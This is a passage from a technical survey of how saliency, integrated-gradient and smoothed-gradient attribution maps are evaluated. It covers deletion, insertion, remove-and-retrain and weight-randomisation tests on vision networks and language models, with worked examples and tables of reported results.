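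A good map gives the highest scores to the pixels that the output depends on, so its curve drops early and the area under it is small. The insertion test instead starts from a picture that contains only the fill value and restores the original pixels, highest score first, so the curve for a good map rises early and the area under it is large.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels, whereas infidelity also uses the sizes of the scores. The areas under the curves are suited to comparing maps of the same network. A network that starts at a probability of 0.99 has a larger deletion area than one that starts at 0.60, even if both curves fall at the same relative rate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore normalises the areas before comparing networks whose outputs are calibrated differently.

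### Necessity and sufficiency

Wang and colleagues borrow the ideas of necessity and sufficiency from logic. A condition is necessary for a statement if the statement fails without it, and sufficient if it makes the statement true by itself. In "(A and B) or (C and D)", no single letter is necessary or sufficient, but the pair A and B is sufficient. Pixels are similar, since a network can often recognise a dog from either its head or its body.

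Necessity ordering is a version of the deletion area. Let $M$ be the number of pixels with positive scores, $R_m$ the output after removing the $m$ highest-scored pixels, and $y_b$ the output for a completely blank picture:

$$\text{N-Ord} = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\max(R_m - y_b,\, 0)$$

Lower is better. Sufficiency ordering uses $R'_m$, the output when only the $m$ highest-scored pixels appear on the blank picture, and higher is better:

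$$\text{S-Ord} = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\big(\min(R'_m,\, R'_M) - y_b\big)$$

The paper's formula subtracts the output for the original picture instead of $y_b$. This shifts every method's score on a given picture by the same amount, so the rankings don't change.

A small example shows why one test is not enough. Let $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and let a third feature, $x_3$, have no effect. All three features equal 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The table gives the output at every step for three possible maps.

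| Map | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Order | Output during removal | Output during addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| B | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

Removal cannot distinguish A from B, even though A's highest score goes to the useless feature and B's goes to a feature that is sufficient by itself. Addition distinguishes A from B but not B from C. Only removal shows that $x_2$ should rank above $x_3$, as it does in C.

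N-Ord can even rank the worse map higher. It removes only pixels with positive scores, and B gives $x_2$ a score of zero, so $x_2$ is never removed and the output stays at 1. N-Ord is then 0.75 for A, 1 for B and 0.67 for C, which puts A ahead of B. S-Ord is 0.50 for A and 0.67 for both B and C. Removing all the pixels, including those with zero or negative scores, avoids this problem.

### Proportionality

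Two maps can rank the pixels identically but differ greatly in how much each pixel seems to matter. Proportionality requires equal shares of the total score to account for equal changes in output. To test this, Wang and colleagues remove pixels in two orders, highest score first and lowest score first, and compare the outputs whenever both orders have removed the same share $k$ of the positive score.

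Call these outputs $R(k)$ for the highest-first order and $\hat{R}(k)$ for the lowest-first order, and let $y_0$ be the output for the original picture. Total proportionality for necessity is

$$\text{TPN} = \frac{1}{r\,y_0}\int_0^1 \big|R(k) - \hat{R}(k)\big|\,dk, \qquad r = \min\!\left(\frac{y_b}{R_M},\, 1\right)$$

Total proportionality for sufficiency adds pixels to a blank picture instead:

$$\text{TPS} = \frac{1}{r'\,y_0}\int_0^1 \big|R'(k) - \hat{R}'(k)\big|\,dk, \qquad r' = \min\!\left(\frac{R'_M}{y_0},\, 1\right)$$

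Lower scores are better for both. The factors $r$ and $r'$ penalise a map if removing all its positive pixels leaves much of the output intact, or if adding them all fails to restore it.

Suppose $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and both inputs are 1. One map scores the inputs 2/3 and 1/3, which exactly matches their shares of the output. A second map scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both maps rank the inputs in the same order, so N-Ord is 1.33 for both. But the second map gives $x_1$ 90% of the total score, although $x_1$ accounts for only 67% of the output. If straight lines join the points on each curve and there is no penalty, TPN is 0 for the first map and 0.23 for the second.

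A low TPN is less informative on photographs. If a map gave every pixel the same score and a program broke the ties at random, removing one random half of the pixels would lower the output about as much as removing the other half, so this useless map would get a low TPN. TPN is also low if the output collapses as soon as any pixels turn black, because both curves fall together.

### Results on ImageNet

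Wang and colleagues applied the four measures to 9,600 ImageNet pictures and VGG16, an older convolutional network. They also tested four other methods. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a baseline, and GradCAM makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and guided backpropagation change the rules for passing signals backward through the network. The results are box plots without printed values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

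| Measure | Methods that did relatively well | The three gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity ordering | DeepLIFT | IG better than the saliency map |
| Sufficiency ordering | GradCAM | No lead for any of them |
| Proportionality for necessity | Saliency map, IG and SG, by a small margin | IG not clearly better than the saliency map, SG less variable |
| Proportionality for sufficiency | LRP and guided backpropagation, by a small margin | IG not clearly better than the saliency map, SG less variable |

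No method won on all four measures, so the results support a weaker claim than "IG and SG outperform saliency maps". IG had an advantage in ranking necessary pixels. SG had a narrower spread on proportionality, which means its results varied less from picture to picture, but not necessarily that its typical result was better.

Even IG's advantage may be partly due to the test's set-up. IG used a black baseline, and the test typically replaced pixels with black, the same value IG had used to compute its scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that IG did no better on proportionality because completeness fixes the sum of all the scores but does not guarantee that a smaller share of them matches its effect on the output.

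They use a stop-sign detector to show how to choose between the measures. If the pole is necessary to the network's answer, the network will miss signs without poles. If the pole is sufficient, the network will report signs where there are only poles. Missed signs are more dangerous, so an engineer should prefer a method that does well on necessity.

### The unfamiliar-input objection

A photograph with thousands of black pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the network has lost important evidence, or because it responds unpredictably to such pictures. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same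 way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to recognise most of the pictures, and most of the drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with altered pictures.

For their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), they computed each method's maps for all the training and test pictures, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, and trained five new networks from scratch at each level. Replacing the top pixels of a good map should remove what a network needs, so lower accuracy is better. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better.

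The table shows percent accuracy on the datasets Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes) when a tenth of the pixels remain. Squared SG averages the squares of the gradients, and the edge filter marks edges in the picture without using the network.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
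| Edge filter | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| IG | 60.30 | 62.64 | 80.87 | 82.35 |
| SG | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| Squared SG | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |

On unaltered pictures, the networks reached 66.65% accuracy on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101. Removing the 90% of pixels that SG ranked highest therefore lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on either dataset. All three methods did worse than a random ranking in the removal test, and their order was the opposite of the one claimed, with the plain gradient best and SG worst. The pattern was the same on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed, where accuracy was 63.53% for the random ranking, 66.75% for the plain gradient, 68.20% for IG and 11.09% for squared SG.

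The reverse test supports the claim. When the top 10% of pixels were kept, smoothed gradients did best, followed by integrated gradients and then the plain gradient, and all three beat the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues give this test less weight because it separated the methods less sharply across the levels.

For each of the three methods, the two columns for a dataset are nearly equal. On Birdsnap, SG's lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels supports 65.02% accuracy and its highest-ranked tenth supports 64.64%. One likely reason is that the lowest-ranked pixels in a signed map have large negative scores, and these pixels may be just as informative as those with large positive scores. Ranking by squared scores, which gives the same order as absolute values, made the plain gradient and IG slightly better than random. The poor removal results therefore do not rule out that the maps contain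 information about important pixels.

### What retraining leaves open

ROAR measures a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their heads, and a map correctly highlights the heads. A new network trained on images with the heads removed can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies, so accuracy barely falls and the correct map scores poorly.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that testing several levels of removal should expose it, because accuracy will drop sharply once all the redundant evidence is gone. They also tested a linear model on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell fairly quickly, which made the bad ranking look useful. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the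 features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

Later studies also found poor results for IG on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy after retraining did not drop for IG until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG did badly, despite satisfying completeness and the sensitivity axiom.

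### Squared smoothed gradients

Squared SG did far better than ordinary SG in the removal test, and the change in the formula is small:

$$\mathrm{SG}^{\mathrm{sq}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}$$

Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. SG gives 0 at every noise level in the middle of the plateau function used earlier. But squared SG gives 0.272 there with noise of standard deviation 1, because about 27% of the noisy copies land on one of the slopes.

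Squared SG takes the mean of the squared gradients, which equals their variance plus the square of their mean. If the mean is small, squared SG is almost the same as VarGrad, which uses only the variance, and VarGrad's results were similar (10.41% on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed). Squaring without averaging brought only small gains.

Squared SG shows where the output reacts strongly to changes but, unlike SG, does not show whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it. Hooker and colleagues found that the original open-source code squares the gradients by default, so readers should check which version a study means by "SmoothGrad".

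### Class information in the mask

The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels highlighted by a good map blanks out the object, but a retrained network can still classify the image correctly from which side is blank. Accuracy then stays high, so the good map fails the test.

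They separate this effect with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $X'$ be the altered picture, $C$ its class and $B$ the mask that marks the removed pixels:

$$I(X';C) = I(X';C \mid B) + I(C;B) - I(C;B \mid X')$$

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test is meant to measure $I(X';C \mid B)$, the information in the remaining pixel values. $I(C;B)$ is the information the mask contains about the class. If all removed pixels have the same colour, a network can read the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and does not offset the mask's contribution.

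The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks. With masks from SG applied to IG, it reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. This could also explain the nearly equal columns in the ROAR table, since a mask that reveals the class raises accuracy whether the top pixels are removed or kept.

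Their remedy, remove-and-debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to spot. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal neighbours, then adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues checked whether the rankings from removing the highest-scored pixels first agree with those from removing the lowest-scored pixels first. A rank correlation of 1 means full agreement and 0 means none.

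| Comparison | Single fill colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because retraining hardly changes the ranking of methods once the removed pixels are filled in less conspicuously. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

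The new fill also changed how smoothing ranked. With a single fill colour and retraining, SG applied to IG ranked last of four IG variants when the highest-scored pixels were removed first, and first when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first. With ROAD's fill, it ranked first in both orders, ahead of ordinary IG and the squared version. Hooker's finding that smoothing makes IG worse may therefore be partly due to the fill. Rong and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, so we cannot use their results to rank it against IG and SG.

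### Blurry maps have an advantage

ROAR and ROAD both favour maps whose top pixels form solid patches. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing 90% of each picture in a set of bird photographs. After retraining, the network's accuracy was 61.95% when they removed random single pixels and 5.33% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither method uses any information from the network. Removing a rectangle does more damage because scattered pixels leave neighbours that show what was there.

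They then blurred ordinary attribution maps before testing them. The blur has no access to the network, so it cannot add information about how the network works, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Among unblurred maps, the smoothness of the mask alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

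This weakens the case for squared SG, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SG and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects. Some of their success probably comes from the shape of the removed area. A comparison can check this by including a random rectangle and a blurred copy of every map. If the blurred saliency map scores as well as SG, the test has measured smoothness.

### The fill can decide the ranking

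Even for a linear model, the best method depends on how the test alters the pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that IG and the gradient times the input are optimal in the deletion test when deleted pixels are set to zero. When the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, they find that the saliency map and SG are optimal.

The earlier forecast of capital from two investments shows why filling pixels with zeros tests their contributions, while adding noise tests slopes. Setting an investment to zero removes its whole contribution, which is larger for the first investment. Changing each investment by 100 dollars moves the forecast by 105 dollars for the first and 1,000 dollars for the second.

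On real networks, the ranking also changed with the fill. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and found the same instability on a vision transformer. Insertion rankings were much steadier because the test starts from a picture of pure fill, and 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the pictures are still very different from those the network was trained on. This is a concern because insertion may favour maps that quickly restore a picture resembling the training images, which could have helped GradCAM on sufficiency ordering.

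None of the usual fills both removed information well and kept the pictures familiar. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, a fill image that produces zero activation in the second-to-last layer. They report a better trade-off between these aims than existing fills give, but a tester must generate a new image for every network. Running the deletion test with two or three ordinary fills is simpler and shows whether the ranking of IG and the saliency map depends on the fill.

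### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and use attention to pass information between them, so results from VGG16 or ResNet-50 may not apply to these models. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares a new method with existing ones, including several built for transformers. In insertion tests with a grey fill, the new method beat IG by 29.02 points, SG by 29.12 and the gradient times the input by 45.54. IG and SG were therefore almost equal, and both still beat the gradient times the input by about 16 points.

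*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) also found IG ahead of the saliency map. In one set of its results, IG scored 19.81 on insertion and 2.53 on deletion, compared with 12.42 and 3.37 for the saliency map. SG's position is less clear. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) tested seven networks, including the transformer ViT-B/16, and found that a smoothed IG with weighted baselines beat SG in the deletion test on all of them. The paper proposes this variant itself, and the result is little evidence of how ordinary IG would perform.

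*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering all three methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer variants. Its faithfulness test alters random sets of pixels and correlates the summed scores of each set with the change in the model's output. The three methods performed almost equally on this test. It used only 20 sets per picture, each covering less than half a percent of the picture, so the changes in output may have been too small to tell the methods apart.

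Max-sensitivity separated the methods better in the same benchmark. SG was the most stable on all eight networks, scoring 0.242 on the ResNet-50 compared with 0.770 for the saliency map and 0.887 for IG. IG was less stable than the saliency map on six of the eight, which contradicts the claim that IG improves on the saliency map. Nishankar and colleagues estimated each value from only three altered copies of a picture, but they averaged the values over 1,000 pictures.

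### Language models

For text, the deletion test masks or removes tokens instead of pixels. Researchers often report comprehensiveness (the drop in output after removing the top tokens) and sufficiency (the drop when only those tokens remain). *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that lower values are better for sufficiency, but not for S-Ord.

Papers also differ on whether a higher deletion score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) treats higher deletion scores and lower insertion scores as better, the reverse of the usual convention for pictures. *DAVE* (2026), a study of vision transformers, also treats a larger deletion area as better. A reader who combines scores from several papers without checking which direction is better can rank the methods backward.

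IG can do well in such a test and still give a narrow explanation. *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the top-ranked tokens in HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Masking IG's top tokens lowered accuracy sharply, but IG concentrated on a few explicitly toxic words and missed others that mattered in context. A test of necessity therefore doesn't show that an explanation is complete, because masking a few words can change the answer even when other words also contributed to it.

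Completeness in the technical sense predicts little about how attributions do on these tests. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured the completeness gap, the difference between the summed scores and the total change in output, and found rank correlations of only −0.26 and −0.22 with how well the attributions did on deletion and insertion. A small gap therefore does not show that the top tokens are the right ones. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation for IG's results on proportionality.

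*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compares the saliency map, IG, the gradient times the input and a random ranking on Llama and Mistral models, but leaves out SG. *GrAInS* uses attributions to steer a model's outputs, so the preference for IG in that study does not show which method would do best in a deletion test.

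## Randomised models and known answers as tests

Deletion and insertion tests give the network altered pictures unlike those it was trained on. Some researchers have avoided this problem by changing the network's weights instead of the picture. Others have avoided it by using tasks or labels that indicate which pixels a correct map should highlight.

### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that the output of an edge filter, which never uses the network, looks much like the maps of some attribution methods. A convincing map may therefore contain no information about what the network learned. Their test has four steps:

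1. Compute the map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downward, layer by layer, until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If a map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomised, it cannot help anyone find errors in what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and also ran it on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results.

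The plain gradient passed because its maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same. The result for IG depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation.

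Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks could only guess on new pictures. The plain gradient and SG gave substantially different maps for these networks than for ones trained on the correct labels. IG's maps changed mostly in sign and still showed the digit's shape clearly, so an analyst could mistake them for maps of a working network.

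### Why the outline survives

IG multiplies gradients by the input, which does not change when the weights do. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black, with value 0, and the rest are white, with value 1. Multiplying the picture by two unrelated lists of random gradients produces two maps that both give every black pixel a score of zero, so the rank correlation between their absolute scores is 0.98. The signed correlation is 0 on average, because the signs on the white pixels are random. Without the multiplication, both correlations would average 0.

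In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, the gradient times the input also kept the outline, as IG did. Multiplying by the input therefore largely explains IG's poor result on absolute maps.

Even without training, a network's architecture can also make the raw gradient reflect the picture's structure. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter to a picture, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so all the pixels there get the same score, while edges stand out.

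### Randomising only the last layer

Yeh and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on a ResNet-50, randomising only its final layer. The table gives the average rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, so lower values mean the map changed more. "Square" is the explanation with the lowest infidelity when the perturbations remove square patches.

| Scores | Plain gradient | SG | IG | SG applied to IG | Square |
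|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Absolute | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that all the signed maps pass. SG's signed maps changed the most and IG's the least. With absolute values, the plain gradient changed slightly more than SG or IG, so neither integration nor smoothing improved the result. The paper reports no margins of error, and differences of a few hundredths are too small to rank the methods.

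The high absolute correlations are partly due to the design. If $h_k$ are the values in the second-to-last layer and $w_{ck}$ the final weights for class $c$, then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Randomising the final layer changes only $w_{ck}$. A pixel that strongly affects many of the $h_k$ will tend to get a large score with either set of weights, although the sign may flip. Yeh and colleagues probably also multiplied these maps by the picture, as they did with their other ImageNet maps, which would make the maps from the two sets of weights more similar. They observed that the gradient-based maps in this test concentrated on bright objects.

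They take Square's low correlation of 0.28 as evidence that explanations with low infidelity are faithful to the model. The other four methods do not show this pattern. The plain gradient had the highest infidelity of the four on ImageNet (0.25, compared with 0.23 or 0.24 for the others), but its absolute maps changed the most.

### Noise can pass the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a good attribution must depend on the learned weights. Their objection is to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One common measure of change is the structural similarity index, which compares two maps patch by patch. It includes the factor

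$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get one of the best possible scores.

The randomisation test puts smoothing at a disadvantage. Suppose every map is the sum of a pattern that depends only on the picture and the architecture, with variance 1, and noise that differs between networks, with variance 4. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is then $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. If smoothing reduces the variance of the noise to 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.8. The smoothed map scores much worse on the test, although smoothing has removed only noise. In Yeh and colleagues' results,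 smoothing the plain gradient raised the absolute correlation, as this argument predicts, but lowered the signed one.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which covers parts of the picture with a blurred copy and measures the drop in the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better there than the plain gradient, the gradient times the input and IG, even though they do badly when the weights are randomised. However, the occlusion test used patches 15 pixels wide, which may favour smooth maps, as ROAR does. Several of the researchers also helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome.

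### What randomisation leaves unchanged

Randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower layers as trained. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after $g$ is randomised.

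They found this by randomising the upper layers of a VGG-16 network. Both before and after randomisation, LRP maps gave low scores to grass and the surface of a lake, and large scores to outlines and facial features. This argument no longer applies at the last stage of the test, when no trained layer remains. The result for the fully random network is therefore the most informative about whether a method depends on learned weights at all.

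The test can also mislead when a network has skip connections, which carry signals past a layer. In a ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with their old values. A faithful map should then change little, but under the test a small change counts as a failure. Anyone running the test should report how much the outputs changed as well as how much the maps changed.

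The test is still used. In 2025, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to a new vision transformer and took the low similarity of the maps as evidence that they showed what the model used. Binder and colleagues' argument about noise weakens that inference, because low similarity shows only that the maps changed.

### Tasks that hide a method's dependence on the model

A method may also fail a randomisation test because the task is too easy. An MNIST picture contains only one digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it. Their maps would be similar even with a perfect attribution method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ.

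One task used pictures of digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network learned to name the added shape and another learned to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The correct map for the same picture is therefore different for each network. Another task used two photographs side by side, one from a group of classes that determined the label and one from a group that the network should ignore. For example, an espresso next to a baboon had the label "espresso".

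On these tasks both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed from those for a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test, but that failure may be due as much to the pictures as to the method. Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps without measuring accuracy over many pictures, and they did not test IG or SG. Their design still suits all three methods, because it uses unaltered pictures and requires the map to change in a known direction.

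### Can people find the feature that the network uses?

Yeh and colleagues used a similar design to test whether maps help people. Each picture showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network on pictures whose photograph always matched the caption, and another after replacing 60% of the photographs with random ones. To check what each network had learned, they gave it only one half of the input:

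| Network | Accuracy with photograph only | Accuracy with caption only |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs always matched | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Photographs often replaced | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The first network relied on the photograph and the second on the caption. Sixteen people then saw maps for both networks and had to say whether each one relied on the photograph or the caption. Each person judged four kinds of map for each network, giving 32 judgements per kind. Guessing would be right half the time.

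| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| SG | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
| IG | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Lowest-infidelity explanation | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

The three methods' scores are one correct answer apart, and none is distinguishable from guessing. Even for IG, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 69%. Reliably detecting a true difference of six percentage points would take about 1,000 judgements per method. The study therefore provides no evidence that IG or SG explains a network to people better than the plain gradient does.

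The fourth explanation clearly beat guessing, which would produce 28 or more correct answers about once in 100,000 attempts. But it had an advantage over the other methods, because Yeh and colleagues defined its perturbations as the removal of the left or right half of the picture, the same two options that people had to choose between. To have zero infidelity, its scores only need to add up correctly within each half. A map could achieve this by showing each half with a brightness proportional to the effect of removing it. The result shows that an explanation works well when it fits the question, but not that this one would find an unexpected feature.

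Yeh and colleagues also conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human judgement, because the explanations rank in the same order in both columns. Most of that agreement comes from the fourth explanation, and a couple of different answers would have changed the order of the other three.

A program could run this test on thousands of pictures, without asking people, by measuring what share of each map's score falls in the half that the network uses. This would not show whether people understand the maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* also builds in a known answer, by training a network to respond to a small trigger pattern, which is then the correct explanation for that response. Such triggers are compact and strong, so a method that finds them may still do badly when the evidence is spread over a whole picture.

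### Scoring maps against object boxes

Most photographs come without a planted feature, but many ImageNet pictures have a box drawn around the object. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang and colleagues used these boxes to compare maps for 1,500 pictures that the networks classified correctly. They left out pictures in which the box covered 80% or more of the area. They used four measures, all of which are better when higher:

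- *Localisation* compares the box with the pixels that have positive scores, dividing the area they share by the total area that either covers.
- *Energy game* is the share of the total positive score that lies inside the box.
- *Positive percentage* is the positive score inside the box divided by the total absolute score there.
- *Concentration* is higher when large scores inside the box lie close to the map's centre of mass.

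The robust network in the table is a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, and the standard one is an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Network | Measure | Saliency map | Gradient × input | SG | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Localisation | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| | Energy game | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Positive percentage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | Concentration | 3.92 | 3.94 | 4.06 | 3.97 |
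| Robust | Localisation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| | Energy game | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| | Positive percentage | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | Concentration | 4.10 | 4.25 | 4.23 | 4.37 |

On the standard network, SG put the largest share of its positive score inside the box, and IG came second. On the robust network, IG came first and SG second, the same reversal as in the stability tests. The gradient times the input scored 0.63 on the robust network, so multiplying by the input could account for more than half of IG's lead over the saliency map.

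A map of random scores gives a reference point for these results. If half of its scores are positive and the box covers half the picture, its localisation is $0.25/0.75 = 0.33$, and its energy game and positive percentage are both 0.50. If the boxes in this study averaged about half the picture, the saliency map did no better than random on the standard network, and only SG's energy game score was noticeably above random.

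A constant map scores even higher on two of the measures. If every pixel gets the same positive score and the box covers half the picture, localisation is 0.50 and positive percentage is 1.00, both higher than for any method in the study. Including a random map and a constant map in the comparison would show how much of a score reflects the size of the box.

### The argument from decision boundaries

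Wang and colleagues think an explanation of a classifier should describe the nearby decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A linear classifier has one flat boundary perpendicular to its weights, and the saliency map, SG and the average gradient in IG all recover those weights.

A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of the input space, and its decision boundary consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an input describes only the region containing that input, but the nearest piece of the boundary may lie in a different region. For example, suppose a network chooses class A when $\min(x_1, 3x_2)$ is positive, and the input is $(2, 1)$. Lowering $x_2$ by 1 is enough to reach the boundary, whereas $x_1$ would have to fall by 2. But the saliency map attributes the output entirely to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller than $3x_2$ at this input.

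| Attribution | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 | 0 |
| SG, σ = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| SG, σ = 1 | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| IG, baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

With enough noise, SG captures the slope near the closer boundary. The last row shows what Wang and colleagues call boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), which is IG with the nearest boundary point as the baseline. The two versions of IG give opposite answers because one starts from zero and the other from the point where the decision changes.

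The stability of a saliency map limits how far it can be from describing the nearest boundary. Let $x'$ be the nearest boundary point and $n$ the gradient there. If $\lambda$ is the attribution robustness of the saliency map over a neighbourhood that includes $x'$, then

$$\|n - \mathrm{SM}(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

This follows from the definition of $\lambda$. It is a reason to value stable maps beyond their consistency, since a map that barely changes on the way to the boundary also describes the boundary. For one-layer networks, Wang and colleagues show that more smoothing brings the smoothed-gradient map closer to the gradient at the boundary.

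Their measurements support part of the argument. On ImageNet, the average distance between the saliency map and the gradient at the nearest boundary fell from 8.48 for the standard network to 0.41 for the robust one. Smaller gradients may explain some of this drop, since Yeh and colleagues' analysis indicates that adversarial training tends to shrink gradients. On the standard network, saliency maps closer to the boundary gradient also had better localisation and energy game scores, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46.

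However, the gradient at the nearest boundary was no better than the ordinary saliency map on the standard network, with the same scores of 0.33, 0.47 and 0.50 on the first three measures. BIG did better, at 0.38, 0.54 and 0.87, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its passing several nearby boundary pieces. SG still had a slightly higher energy game score, at 0.55. BIG also needs a search for adversarial examples, which succeeded for only 72.1% of the pictures on the standard network. When the search failed, the program used the last point it had reached.

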